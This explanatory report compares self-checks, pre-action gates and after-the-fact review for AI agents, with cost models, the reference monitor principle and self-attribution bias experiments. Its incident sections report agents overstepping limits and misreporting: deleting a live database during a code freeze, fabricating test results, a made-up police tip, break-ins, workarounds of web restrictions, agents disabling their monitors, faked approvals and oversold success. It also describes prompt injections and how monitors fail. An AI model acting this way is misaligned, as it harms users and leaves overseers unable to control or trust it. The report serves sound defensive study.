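# Separate reviewers and self-judging loops in AI agents

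## Where a check can sit in an agent's loop

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation, such as by editing files, running commands, sending email or altering a customer's record. People use agents to write software, answer support requests and do clerical work, often for long stretches without watching each step. Some of those steps do damage. The agent may misread the request, or take an over-eager action, which is meant to help the user but goes beyond what they authorised. It may also follow a prompt injection, an instruction someone planted in a web page, file or message to redirect any agent that reads it.

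Developers put checks at different points in an agent's loop. In some systems, a second model or a person must approve an action before it happens. In others, the agent acts on its own judgement, and the agent or another reviewer checks the work afterwards. A check's position strongly affects what it can catch and how much time and money it takes.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message with no tool call. One request can lead to hundreds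 of tool calls. The model doing the task is the executor, and the full record of a run (instructions, messages, tool calls and results) is the trajectory.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the pattern of prompting a large language model to alternate between written reasoning, actions, and observations of what each action returned. They also labelled samples of failed question-answering runs by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the sampled failures when the model could only reason, and for none when it could also search Wikipedia. Faulty reasoning accounted for 16% of failures without search and 47% with it. Tool results seem to correct an agent's factual errors more readily than its poor decisions.

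Suppose a user writes, "My disk is nearly full, clear out the old files in Documents." The executor requests a listing, and the harness returns 400 names with dates. The executor selects files untouched for two years and proposes a command that would delete the folder `scans-2021`, which holds the only copy of the user's tax records. Nothing has been deleted yet, because the model's output is text and only the harness can run the command.

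### Four arrangements

A developer who wants to protect the tax records can put a check before or after that deletion. Either the executor or a separate reviewer (another model call or a person) can do the check.

| Arrangement | Who judges | When | What the judge sees | Can it stop the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check before acting | The executor | Before it issues the tool call | Its own conversation, including the reasoning that led to the deletion | Only if the executor changes its mind |
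| Self-check afterwards | The executor | After the deletion, often just before it reports to the user | The same conversation, plus the command's output | No |
| Separate after-the-fact review | Another model call or a person | After the action or at the end of the task | Whatever the developer passes on: the trajectory, the remaining files, the final report | No |
| Separate gate | Another model call or a person | After the proposal, before the harness runs it | The proposed command and as much of the trajectory as the developer supplies | Yes |

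Self-checks are the easiest to build, since they need only a few lines in the prompt. Codex's executor, for instance, applies instructions in its prompt on when to ask the user for permission to run a command. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent with self-checks at both ends of a task. After reading a plan it intends to carry out, the agent is prompted to look for ambiguities, and it asks the user about any unresolved choice that matters. Before reporting, it is prompted to review its results if it has executed a plan or passed a threshold, by default ten tool calls or five minutes of execution. On the cleanup task, the agent might well notice in the first review that "old" could mean several things. In the second, it might notice what was in the folder, but by then it could only admit the mistake or look for a backup. Self-correction methods for coding agents elaborate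 on these two checks.

The weakness of a self-check is that nothing outside the executor enforces it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that self-critique runs under the agent's own authority, and that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses it. They distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent consults a check but may skip it, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing the check. Instructions in a prompt make a bad action less likely but don't rule it out.

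A separate after-the-fact reviewer usually works in a fresh context, a new conversation that does not contain the executor's earlier turns. Its advantage over every earlier check is that it can inspect the consequences. But some consequences are hard to see. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls these silent failures, such as when a test passes because it does not cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted, or when a reviewing model overlooks a subtly wrong edit. A reviewer given only a list of the user's remaining documents cannot tell that the tax records ever existed, while one given the trajectory will find the deletion command but perhaps nothing about what the folder held. After-the-fact review is still the only option for some organisations. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a company that rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intercept the agent's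 actions.

A separate gate sits between the proposal of a tool call and its execution. The harness passes the proposed call to a reviewer and runs it only if the reviewer approves. OpenAI's Codex Auto-review and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both use a model as the reviewer, but a few lines of ordinary code can also fill that role. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents the points where Claude Code users can attach such code. One kind of hook runs before a tool call and can block it. Another runs after the call has succeeded and can only report a problem to the model, because, as Anthropic put it in an earlier version of the documentation, the "tool already ran".

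The worked example in that reference is close to the cleanup task. A script searches proposed deletion commands for `rm -rf`, the usual Unix way to delete a folder and everything in it, and refuses any command that contains it. Claude Code shows the model the reason, and the run continues. The script would save the tax records if the executor used `rm -rf`, but it would not catch `find scans-2021 -delete`, which removes the same folder. It would also refuse the documentation's own example, the deletion of a temporary build folder, which is probably harmless. This dozen-line script can therefore make both errors that a gate can make: it can stop a harmless action (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a miss).

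Real systems mix these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists approval before execution and review after it as common patterns, along with escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, halts it so that a person can decide. A reviewer can also judge the whole plan before the executor starts. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a check on the plan can reject it before anything irreversible happens but needs a complete plan, while a check on each action can handle improvisation but cannot judge steps that the executor has not yet generated. A gate that sees only single actions, and not the trajectory, also misses harm that lies only in the sequence. Kaptein and colleagues observe that reading a customer database and sending an email are each ordinary, but an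 external email straight after the read may be a leak.

### What a gate needs in order to hold

Security engineers faced much the same problem with shared computers half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on machines whose users held different security clearances, and any of whom might run a hostile program. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell system of the day failed the last two requirements. Its hardware check on memory access lapsed whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, and the operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,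 was far too large to verify.

By these standards a self-check fails, because a planted instruction that redirects the executor sits in the same conversation as the judgement. A separate model reviewer is harder to tamper with, but a large language model is too big to test completely. A developer can, however, keep the code that intercepts the calls small. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, build their monitor by separating this code from the reviewer. The interception code has to be correct. The reviewer, which may be a model or a person, may be wrong or be misled by an injection, so it decides only the cases that a written policy leaves open.

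Two further principles date from the 1970s. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, so any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval is suspect. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause a loss. A separate gate applies this second principle to an agent by having the executor propose actions and the reviewer approve them, so harm requires both to fail. The protection this adds depends on how different the two are, because if the same planted text can deceive both, a single deception is again enough to cause harm.

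Complete mediation is hard to achieve when an agent has many ways to act. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user adds from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A gate on tool calls can also miss what a script does. If the executor writes `cleanup.py` and then proposes to run it, the gate receives the line `python cleanup.py` and may miss the deletions inside the script. Hempel and colleagues therefore run the agent in a small virtual machine and put the monitor at its edge, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all appear as file and network operations.

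*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) shows in an experiment how much the position of a check can matter. In every version, the rule was that the agent must complete a verification step before changing a record. In one version, software tracked which phase of the work the agent seemed to have reached and enforced the rule by phase. In that version, 4.4% of changes were unauthorised, no better than the baseline agent's 4.3%. In another version, the harness applied the rule to each write call, and none of 467 calls went through before verification. This version completed 49% of its tasks, about the same as the baseline's 46% and well above the phase-based version's 20%. It cost 2.2 cents per task, compared with 1.6 cents for the phase-based version.

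### Rare harm and false blocks

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so a gate with a low false-block rate can still block more harmless actions than harmful ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a gate with 90% recall (the share of harmful actions it catches) and a 0.5% false-block rate stops 9 of the harmful actions and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Roughly 15% of its 59 refusals are justified. To make justified and unjustified refusals equal in number, the developer would have to cut the false-block rate to 0.09%.

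Accuracy is a poor guide here. The gate makes 51 errors in 10,000 decisions, so it is right 99.5% of the time, but approving every action would be right 99.9% of the time and would stop no harmful ones. False blocks also add up over a long task. If they occur independently, a task of 100 harmless actions has a 39% chance of at least one false block.

Hempel and colleagues measured how much over-refusal can reduce an agent's usefulness. They tested the KAIROS monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material an agent reads. In a strict setting, the monitor refused every action that its policy did not clearly allow, and the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. When the monitor instead held doubtful actions for a reviewer to decide, the agent completed 85.1%, about the same as the 82.7% completed by an agent with no defence. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time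 with the reviewer, compared with 47.0% with no defence. The strict setting was not measurably safer than using the reviewer, given the variation between repeated runs. Kaptein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an engine that blocks every task has no violations but also produces no output.

### When a gate pays

Whether to accept those false blocks depends on how much would be lost under the alternative. The table below compares a system that has only a gate with one that has only later review. Its values are invented, and it omits the cost of the later review itself.

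| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of actions that are harmful | 0.001 |
| *H* | Loss from one harmful action | $200 |
| *m* | Gate's miss rate, counting harmful actions that never reach it | 0.1 |
| *f* | Gate's false-block rate | 0.005 |
| *c* | Cost of one false block | $10 |
| *L* | Cost of delay per action | $0.02 |
| *q* | Share of harm that later review finds | 0.8 |
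| *u* | Share of the loss that can be undone once found | 0 or 1 |

With a gate, the expected cost per action has three parts: the harm that slips through, the false blocks and the delay.

*pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fc* + *L*

With later review, every harmful action goes ahead, and the reviewer then recovers a fraction *qu* of the loss. The expected cost per action is

*pH*(1 − *qu*)

The gate is better when its cost is the lower of the two. Moving the harm to one side gives

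*pH*(1 − *qu* − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*fc* + *L*

The bracket on the left is the share of harm that the gate prevents, 1 − *m*, minus the share that later review repairs, *qu*. If review repairs at least as much as the gate prevents, the bracket is zero or negative, and the gate is not the better choice of the two, however large the loss.

With the invented values, the right-hand side is about 7 cents per action. If nothing can be undone (*u* = 0), the left-hand side is 0.001 × $200 × 0.9, or 18 cents, and the gate pays for itself more than twice over. If everything can be undone once somebody finds it (*u* = 1), the left-hand side is 0.001 × $200 × 0.1, or 2 cents, and later review is cheaper. The two sides are equal at about *u* = 0.69 if the other values stay fixed. If the loss per harmful action varies instead, the gate pays for itself above roughly $78 when nothing can be undone and above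 roughly $700 when everything can.

The value of *u* can change from one tool call to the next within a single product. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can rewind to, but Anthropic warns that these do not track files changed by shell commands. An edit made with the agent's file-editing tool is therefore easy to reverse, while deleting a folder with `rm -rf scans-2021` cannot be undone unless the user has a backup. This favours a gate on actions that are hard to reverse and later review of the rest. Waiting can also make an action harder to reverse, since the backup may be gone by the time a reviewer looks a week later.

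*Look Before You Leap* argues for gates in general on similar grounds, because an agent can recover from the refusal of a valid action but not from corruption that nobody noticed. This argument holds only if *c* and *u* are small. The strict setting of KAIROS suggests that *c* can be large, because a false block in the middle of a job may make the whole job fail. The other inputs are also hard to estimate. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a developer who studies 500 actions should expect to find 0.5 harmful actions on average, and a single disaster can dominate any estimate of *H*.

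A developer can use both a gate and later review. For a developer who already has later review and is considering a gate, the left-hand side becomes *pH*(1 − *qu*)(1 − *m*), if the review finds the same share of the gate's misses as of other harm. With the invented values and *u* = 1, that is 3.6 cents, still less than 7 cents.

KAIROS tries to avoid this trade-off by delaying the decision. The monitor keeps a doubtful change in a copy of the files that only the agent can see, and lets the agent carry on. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a malicious setup guide gets the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves work to the project's history. Such scripts are often legitimate, so the monitor holds this one. When the script later runs and tries to send out the user's private key, the policy blocks the transmission, and the reviewer, now with evidence, discards the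 script. The monitor could hold a deletion of `scans-2021` in the same way, leaving the original folder in place. But if the agent needs a real answer from an outside party, the monitor has to decide before the request is sent.

### What a gate adds in waiting time

When the executor does have to wait for each verdict, the delay is simple to estimate:

added delay = actions × share reviewed × seconds per review

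If a job has 500 actions and each review takes 4 seconds, a gate that reviews every action adds 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour. A gate that reviews 7% of the actions adds 140 seconds, and the delay term *L* in the inequality falls in proportion.

Selective gates use this. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents one for agents that work under a company's policies. The gate checks only proposals to change a record or hand a case to somebody else. A separate model judges whether the policy allows the proposed action, and the gate acts only on confident answers. A proposal that fails goes back to the agent with feedback for a limited number of revisions. This also keeps *c* down, because a false block leads to another attempt and doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

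Reviewing fewer actions raises *m*, because a harmful action that never reaches the reviewer counts as a miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewed 7% contains 95% of the harmful actions and that the reviewer catches 90% of those. The gate as a whole then catches 85.5% of harmful actions, and *m* rises from 0.1 to 0.145. If the developer had picked the 7% at random, the same reviewer would catch 6.3% of them.

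## Agents that acted first and were reviewed later: incidents from 2025 and 2026

When an agent acts before anyone reviews it, the harm depends on how soon someone finds the mistake and how much of it they can reverse. Two incidents differed in both respects. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, but the user noticed within about a day and recovered the data. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, and the police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

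### A deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a Register article in the AI Incident Database. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should alter the software.

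Lemkin described the incident in posts on X on 18 July, one of which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. He wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the application's core pages the day before and made them much better. Then the agent deleted the application's live production database. In the same post, he complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". So the agent had already ignored the freeze instruction before it deleted the database, and Lemkin was still relying on that instruction.

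The freeze worked only as a self-check, because nothing outside the executor enforced it. Lemkin was reviewing the work himself, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. Replit kept checkpoints that a user could return to, but it did not keep an agent doing development work away from live data.

When Lemkin pressed it for an explanation, the agent said it had "destroyed all production data", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an order to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, which would have misled any reviewer who relied on those results.

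The agent correctly reported that the live data was gone, but it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get it back. A rollback returns an application to an earlier saved state. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what the recovery options were.

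Either explanation is a reason to distrust a self-check made after the action. Nearly all the loss was recoverable, so *u* in the earlier inequality was close to 1, but the executor reported it as 0. A user who believed the agent would have given up on data that was still there. The agent's frank admission of guilt may even have made its account of the damage more convincing. Its claim to have panicked is also poor evidence of what went wrong, because it came afterwards, in answer to an upset user. A log of commands and a list of available checkpoints would have been more useful to Lemkin than the confession.

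According to the guide, the rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly, so he had little later work to lose. If he had found it a week later, he would have had to give up a week of changes or find a way to save them separately.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered Lemkin a refund. By 20 July the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. It also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss ideas with the agent without risking live code.

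The separation and the planning mode remove the executor's ability to do this kind of harm rather than adding a reviewer, so nobody has to judge each command correctly. This works well for a user who rarely needs the agent to touch live data, but a user who wants it to change live records still needs some way to decide which changes to allow. In Lemkin's case, a reviewer checking commands before they ran could easily have refused this one based on the freeze instruction and the command itself, without knowing the value of the data.

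### A false police tip, July 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to think up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the model filled in the form to say it might have information about a murder listed on the site. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, reported that the tip was an invented eyewitness account.

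The obvious example task for a page with a tip form is to send a tip, and a model that knows nothing about the case can only do that by making one up. Nobody had asked the model to lie to the police, but the test's instructions left it to work out that performing a task on a real website has effects outside the test.

A check at the police end stopped the tip from doing harm. When officers searched the site's records in October, they found the submission marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. Anthropic can take little credit for that, and a more plausible tip might have got through.

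Anthropic's own checks were mostly after the fact. It kept transcripts of its test runs, and in July it had begun a large review of them. There were also some restrictions on what its models could do. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic sorted the incidents it had found into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
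- submitting a sensitive form on a real website, as in Philadelphia;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches webpages.

In the last group, the harness limited web access in some runs, but the limit failed. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction when it should stop. The Philadelphia tip fits that description less well because, according to the published accounts, nothing was blocking the model. It took an action that it should have recognised as out of bounds.

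The table lists the tip alongside Anthropic's other work on its transcripts that year. The dates come from Anthropic's reports, Fortune, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test |
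| July | Anthropic starts a review of transcripts, beginning with cybersecurity tests |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests |
| August | Anthropic finds the January break-in |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January break-in and a much wider search |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells Philadelphia police about the tip |
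| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report on unintended actions |

There was little to undo in Philadelphia because detectives had not followed up the tip. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. If detectives had followed up the tip, a later apology would not have given them back their time or undone the distress of a family that heard there was a new witness.

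Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Rijo also notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Without both figures, outsiders cannot work out how often a model behaves this way.

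### How a recorded action goes unnoticed

The two incidents differ most in who was watching. Lemkin was using the application when its data vanished. The tip didn't harm Anthropic's staff or break anything they relied on, so they could learn of it only by reading the transcript or hearing from someone outside. Outsiders do sometimes notice what an agent has done, and the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services that Claude used, contacted Anthropic. Nothing prompted the police to do the same, because the tip was in their spam.

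Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and when somebody who can respond learns of it. It is a separate kind of failure from misjudgment, because a reviewer can judge every transcript correctly and still reach the important one too late. In Anthropic's case, the order of the search explains at least part of the delay. According to Rijo, the company began with tests in which models were deliberately probing computer systems and should have had no internet access. It then widened the search to other runs that could have reached the internet, looking first for incidents as severe as the break-ins. It found none, and only then looked for milder ones such as the tip. That order makes sense when nobody can read everything at once, but it means that less severe incidents are found later.

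A search can also miss an incident because it doesn't cover the right transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this happened with the January break-in. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The scan used an agent to search for relevant material, and it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. The January break-in was in that set and went undetected for roughly seven months, until Anthropic found the set in August while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR.

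The company then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The new method found all four cases again, which is reassuring because the old one missed them, but four cases are too few to establish its recall. The first pass also has the same weakness as a selective gate, because a harmful transcript without the expected signs never reaches the second reviewer. A search for break-ins may also miss other kinds of harm. The 481 million transcripts came from many sorts of tests and could have included the tip, which would not have counted as a finding because it was not a break-in.

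Delay matters more when an agent can repeat its mistake. If the behaviour continues at a steady rate, then

harmful actions before discovery = runs per day × share of runs with the harmful action × days of delay

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 runs a day and one in 10,000 includes a harmful submission. If the first harmful submission goes unnoticed for 81 days, about eight more will go out in that time. If someone discovers it after one day, the expected number is 0.1. These rates are invented, but the example shows that quick review can prevent most of the harm from a recurring fault, even though it cannot stop the first instance.

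By August, Anthropic had added an earlier check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is probably the wrong check for the Philadelphia case, because a model asked to perform tasks on webpages is not escaping when it opens one. To catch the tip, a reviewer would have needed to look at what the model was about to submit and to whom.

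### Reviewing afterwards on purpose

Some organisations choose to review agents' work afterwards, as OpenAI does with the coding agents its staff use. The agents work without waiting for approval, and language models then read their trajectories and grade anything suspicious by severity. OpenAI runs several of these monitors over each trajectory, including some older models, so that one can catch what another misses.

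According to results OpenAI gave in 2026, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which the company's safety and security teams reviewed. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious problems such as coherent scheming, a sustained attempt by a model to pursue its own ends against its developers' wishes.

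If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitors raised a moderate alert on at most one trajectory in 20,000. They raised about seven of these alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one. No team could have read all the trajectories, so the monitors are useful mainly because they make human review possible.

It is harder to say how much the monitors miss. According to IT Brief UK, they flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels and found further incidents. That is good evidence about misbehaviour that a user would notice, but not about misbehaviour subtle enough to escape both the employee and the monitors, because neither would have reported it.

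The absence of top-level alerts is similarly limited as evidence. If cases of flagrant scheming were independent and occurred once in 6.7 million trajectories, a perfect monitor would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 20 million. A monitor that detected only half of them would have the same chance if they occurred twice as often. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that such scheming is very rare among these agents, provided that the monitors can detect it.

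The first argument for reviewing agents after they act is that they don't have to wait for approval. If a gate had paused each of 20 million trajectories once, for four seconds, the agents would have waited about two and a half years in total. False alerts are also less disruptive than false blocks, because they take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time but don't interrupt the agent's work. A gate that wrongly stopped one in 1,000 of those trajectories would have interrupted 20,000 jobs. Because nobody is waiting for the verdict, a developer can also use a slower, more capable model as the reviewer.

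A later reviewer can also read the whole trajectory, including the final message. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a study by the research organisation Transluce. A coding agent that was updating a set of tests removed one it could not get to work, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. A gate might reasonably have approved the removal, since programmers often delete obsolete tests. A gate on tool calls would not have checked the false closing message, because it was not a tool call. A reviewer can detect the deception only by comparing that message with the earlier steps.

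Reading many trajectories together also reveals patterns. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overselling success in around 2% of them, or roughly 170. Severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. A developer might dismiss one such session as an accident, but should treat 170 as a likely habit and try to train it out. Anthropic's idea of persistence likewise came from comparing cases across quite different websites and tools.

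Transluce's rates are far higher than OpenAI's alert rate. The two groups defined a serious case differently, and the gap shows how much a reported rate depends on what the reviewer counts. They also studied different agents and users, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's monitors miss most of what happens.

A reviewer that checks actions afterward can't prevent them, which matters most when nobody can undo the action. SecurityBrief New Zealand observed that faster monitoring would make OpenAI's system more valuable for security and could eventually allow checks before actions. The system would then be a gate, with the delays and false blocks that gates cause.

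### A reviewer that the executor can change

After-the-fact review also depends on the reviewer still working when the evidence arrives. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A reviewer is separate only if the executor cannot change it. A different model in a fresh context gives a second opinion, but it is not an independent check if the executor has permission to change the reviewer's code, its settings, or the records it reads.

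Anderson's 1972 requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof applies to both gates and later review. Later review may be more exposed to tampering, because the executor can take many more actions before anyone examines the first. The risk is greater still with coding agents, because their ordinary work is changing software and the monitor is software too. A developer who wants to keep the two separate has to put the monitor beyond the reach of the executor's permissions, so that keeping it intact doesn't depend on the executor's judgement.

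Zhang and colleagues found sessions in which coding agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the harness receives approvals only through the executor, the executor can invent one, so the reviewer has to send its verdict directly to the harness.

Tampering is also hard to notice from the outside, because a disabled monitor and a well-behaved agent both produce no alerts. Staff can help tell them apart by regularly staging misbehaviour that the monitor should catch, as OpenAI's red-teamers do. If no alert appears, that suggests the monitor has stopped working. The interval between tests roughly limits how long a complete failure can go unnoticed.

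## Do models judge their own actions more leniently? The self-attribution experiments

Even a reviewer that nobody has tampered with can fail by being too lenient. An executor that judges its own work might have this problem. A developer can set up this kind of self-review by asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, such as "Was that safe?" This takes little extra computation because the system can reuse most of its earlier processing of the text.

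In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared how models rated their own actions within a conversation with how the same models rated actions in a fresh context. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as something they had already done. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

### One patch, rated in two places

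The code-correctness test gives the model a bug report from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, along with the relevant files. The model then writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug.

In the fresh-context version, the model receives the patch in the first user message of a new conversation, labeled "a proposed code patch", and rates its correctness from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means the patch fails most tests, and 9 or 10 means it should pass them all. Nothing in the message indicates who wrote the patch.

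In the previous-turn version, the same patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks the model to rate "the above patch" on the same scale. In the same-turn version, one message asks the model to write a patch and rate it, and the model gives its score at the end of the reply.

The patch is the same each time, so its quality cannot explain a change in the score. The researchers also ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. The models therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 when they rated the patch in the same reply.

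Scores rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so a developer can't fully restore the lost accuracy by changing the pass mark. Raising it would have worked if every score had risen by the same amount.

The researchers ran similar comparisons on harmful code and on computer use.

| Test | What the model judged | Scale | Result when the action was in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|
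| Code correctness | Patches for bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix | 1 to 10 | AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92 or 0.89 |
| Code harmfulness | Insecure patches that the model wrote after reading a planted comment | 0 to 10 for risk, plus a decision on approval | In one setting, approval was five times as likely |
| Computer use, prepared actions | 200 scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails | 0 to 10 for risk | Risk ratings often fell |
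| Computer use, the model's own actions | Leaks of confidential documents in a simulated office | 0 to 10 for risk | Some ratings fell from 9 or 10 to 0 |

In the code-harmfulness test, the planted comments were written to look like notes from the software's maintainers and asked for unsafe code. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so every approval was a miss and the test could not measure false blocks.

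Claude Opus 4 produced the drops from 9 or 10 to 0 in cases where it had sent confidential documents to outsiders. These drops were occasional, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. A gate acts on each verdict separately, so a few reversals of this size could matter more than a small change in the average.

The paper counts ten models but names eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Every model showed the bias in some tests but not all. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias. The newest model was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. The tests were also short, and the researchers did not study long jobs with many turns, where an executor has much more of its own work in its context.

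### Stated authorship and real authorship

To test whether the bias came from telling the model that the work was its own, Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user message and varied only the stated author. They attributed the patches to the model itself or to another model, or gave no author. Each model's average scores usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Placing the patch in the model's own earlier turn had a much larger effect.

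Real authorship mattered too. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated a patch that it had actually written. When the researchers put another model's patch into the rater's earlier turn, the bias was much weaker and often disappeared, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. (The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the AUROC figures, and one caption suggests that the rater changed along with the authorship. But the same pattern appears in a comparison of many pairs of models.)

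This can mislead developers, who usually test a reviewer on a fixed collection of actions from other sources. A self-check can do very well on that collection and worse once the executor judges its own actions. Suppose a developer blocks any action with a risk score of 7 or more, because that threshold caught nearly every bad action in the collection. If the executor scores its own bad actions two points lower, an action that deserves an 8 will get a 6 and go through.

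The computer-use scenarios are a partial exception, since ratings shifted even though the researchers had written the actions in advance. Results on essays were more mixed. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven out of ten rated an essay as more harmful when it was presented as their own.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work presented at a 2025 workshop, covered ten models and 4,500 samples of ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer use. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The 2026 paper added the coding tests and the comparison between a model's own output and that of other models.

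### Three reasons for a lenient verdict

A lenient verdict can have at least three causes, which need different remedies. The table shows how each cause might lead a reviewer to approve the deletion of `scans-2021`, the folder of tax records in the earlier cleanup task.

| Cause | How it could happen in the cleanup task | Fresh context, same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a turn already taken | The executor has written that the folder is clutter, and its rating stays consistent with that | Removes it | Also removes it, if the reviewer works in its own conversation |
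| Preference for one's own style | The reviewer trusts the executor's explanation because it resembles the reviewer's own writing | Leaves it | Reduces it, though related models may write alike |
| Shared blind spot | The reviewer also assumes that files untouched for two years are disposable | Leaves it | Reduces it, often only a little |

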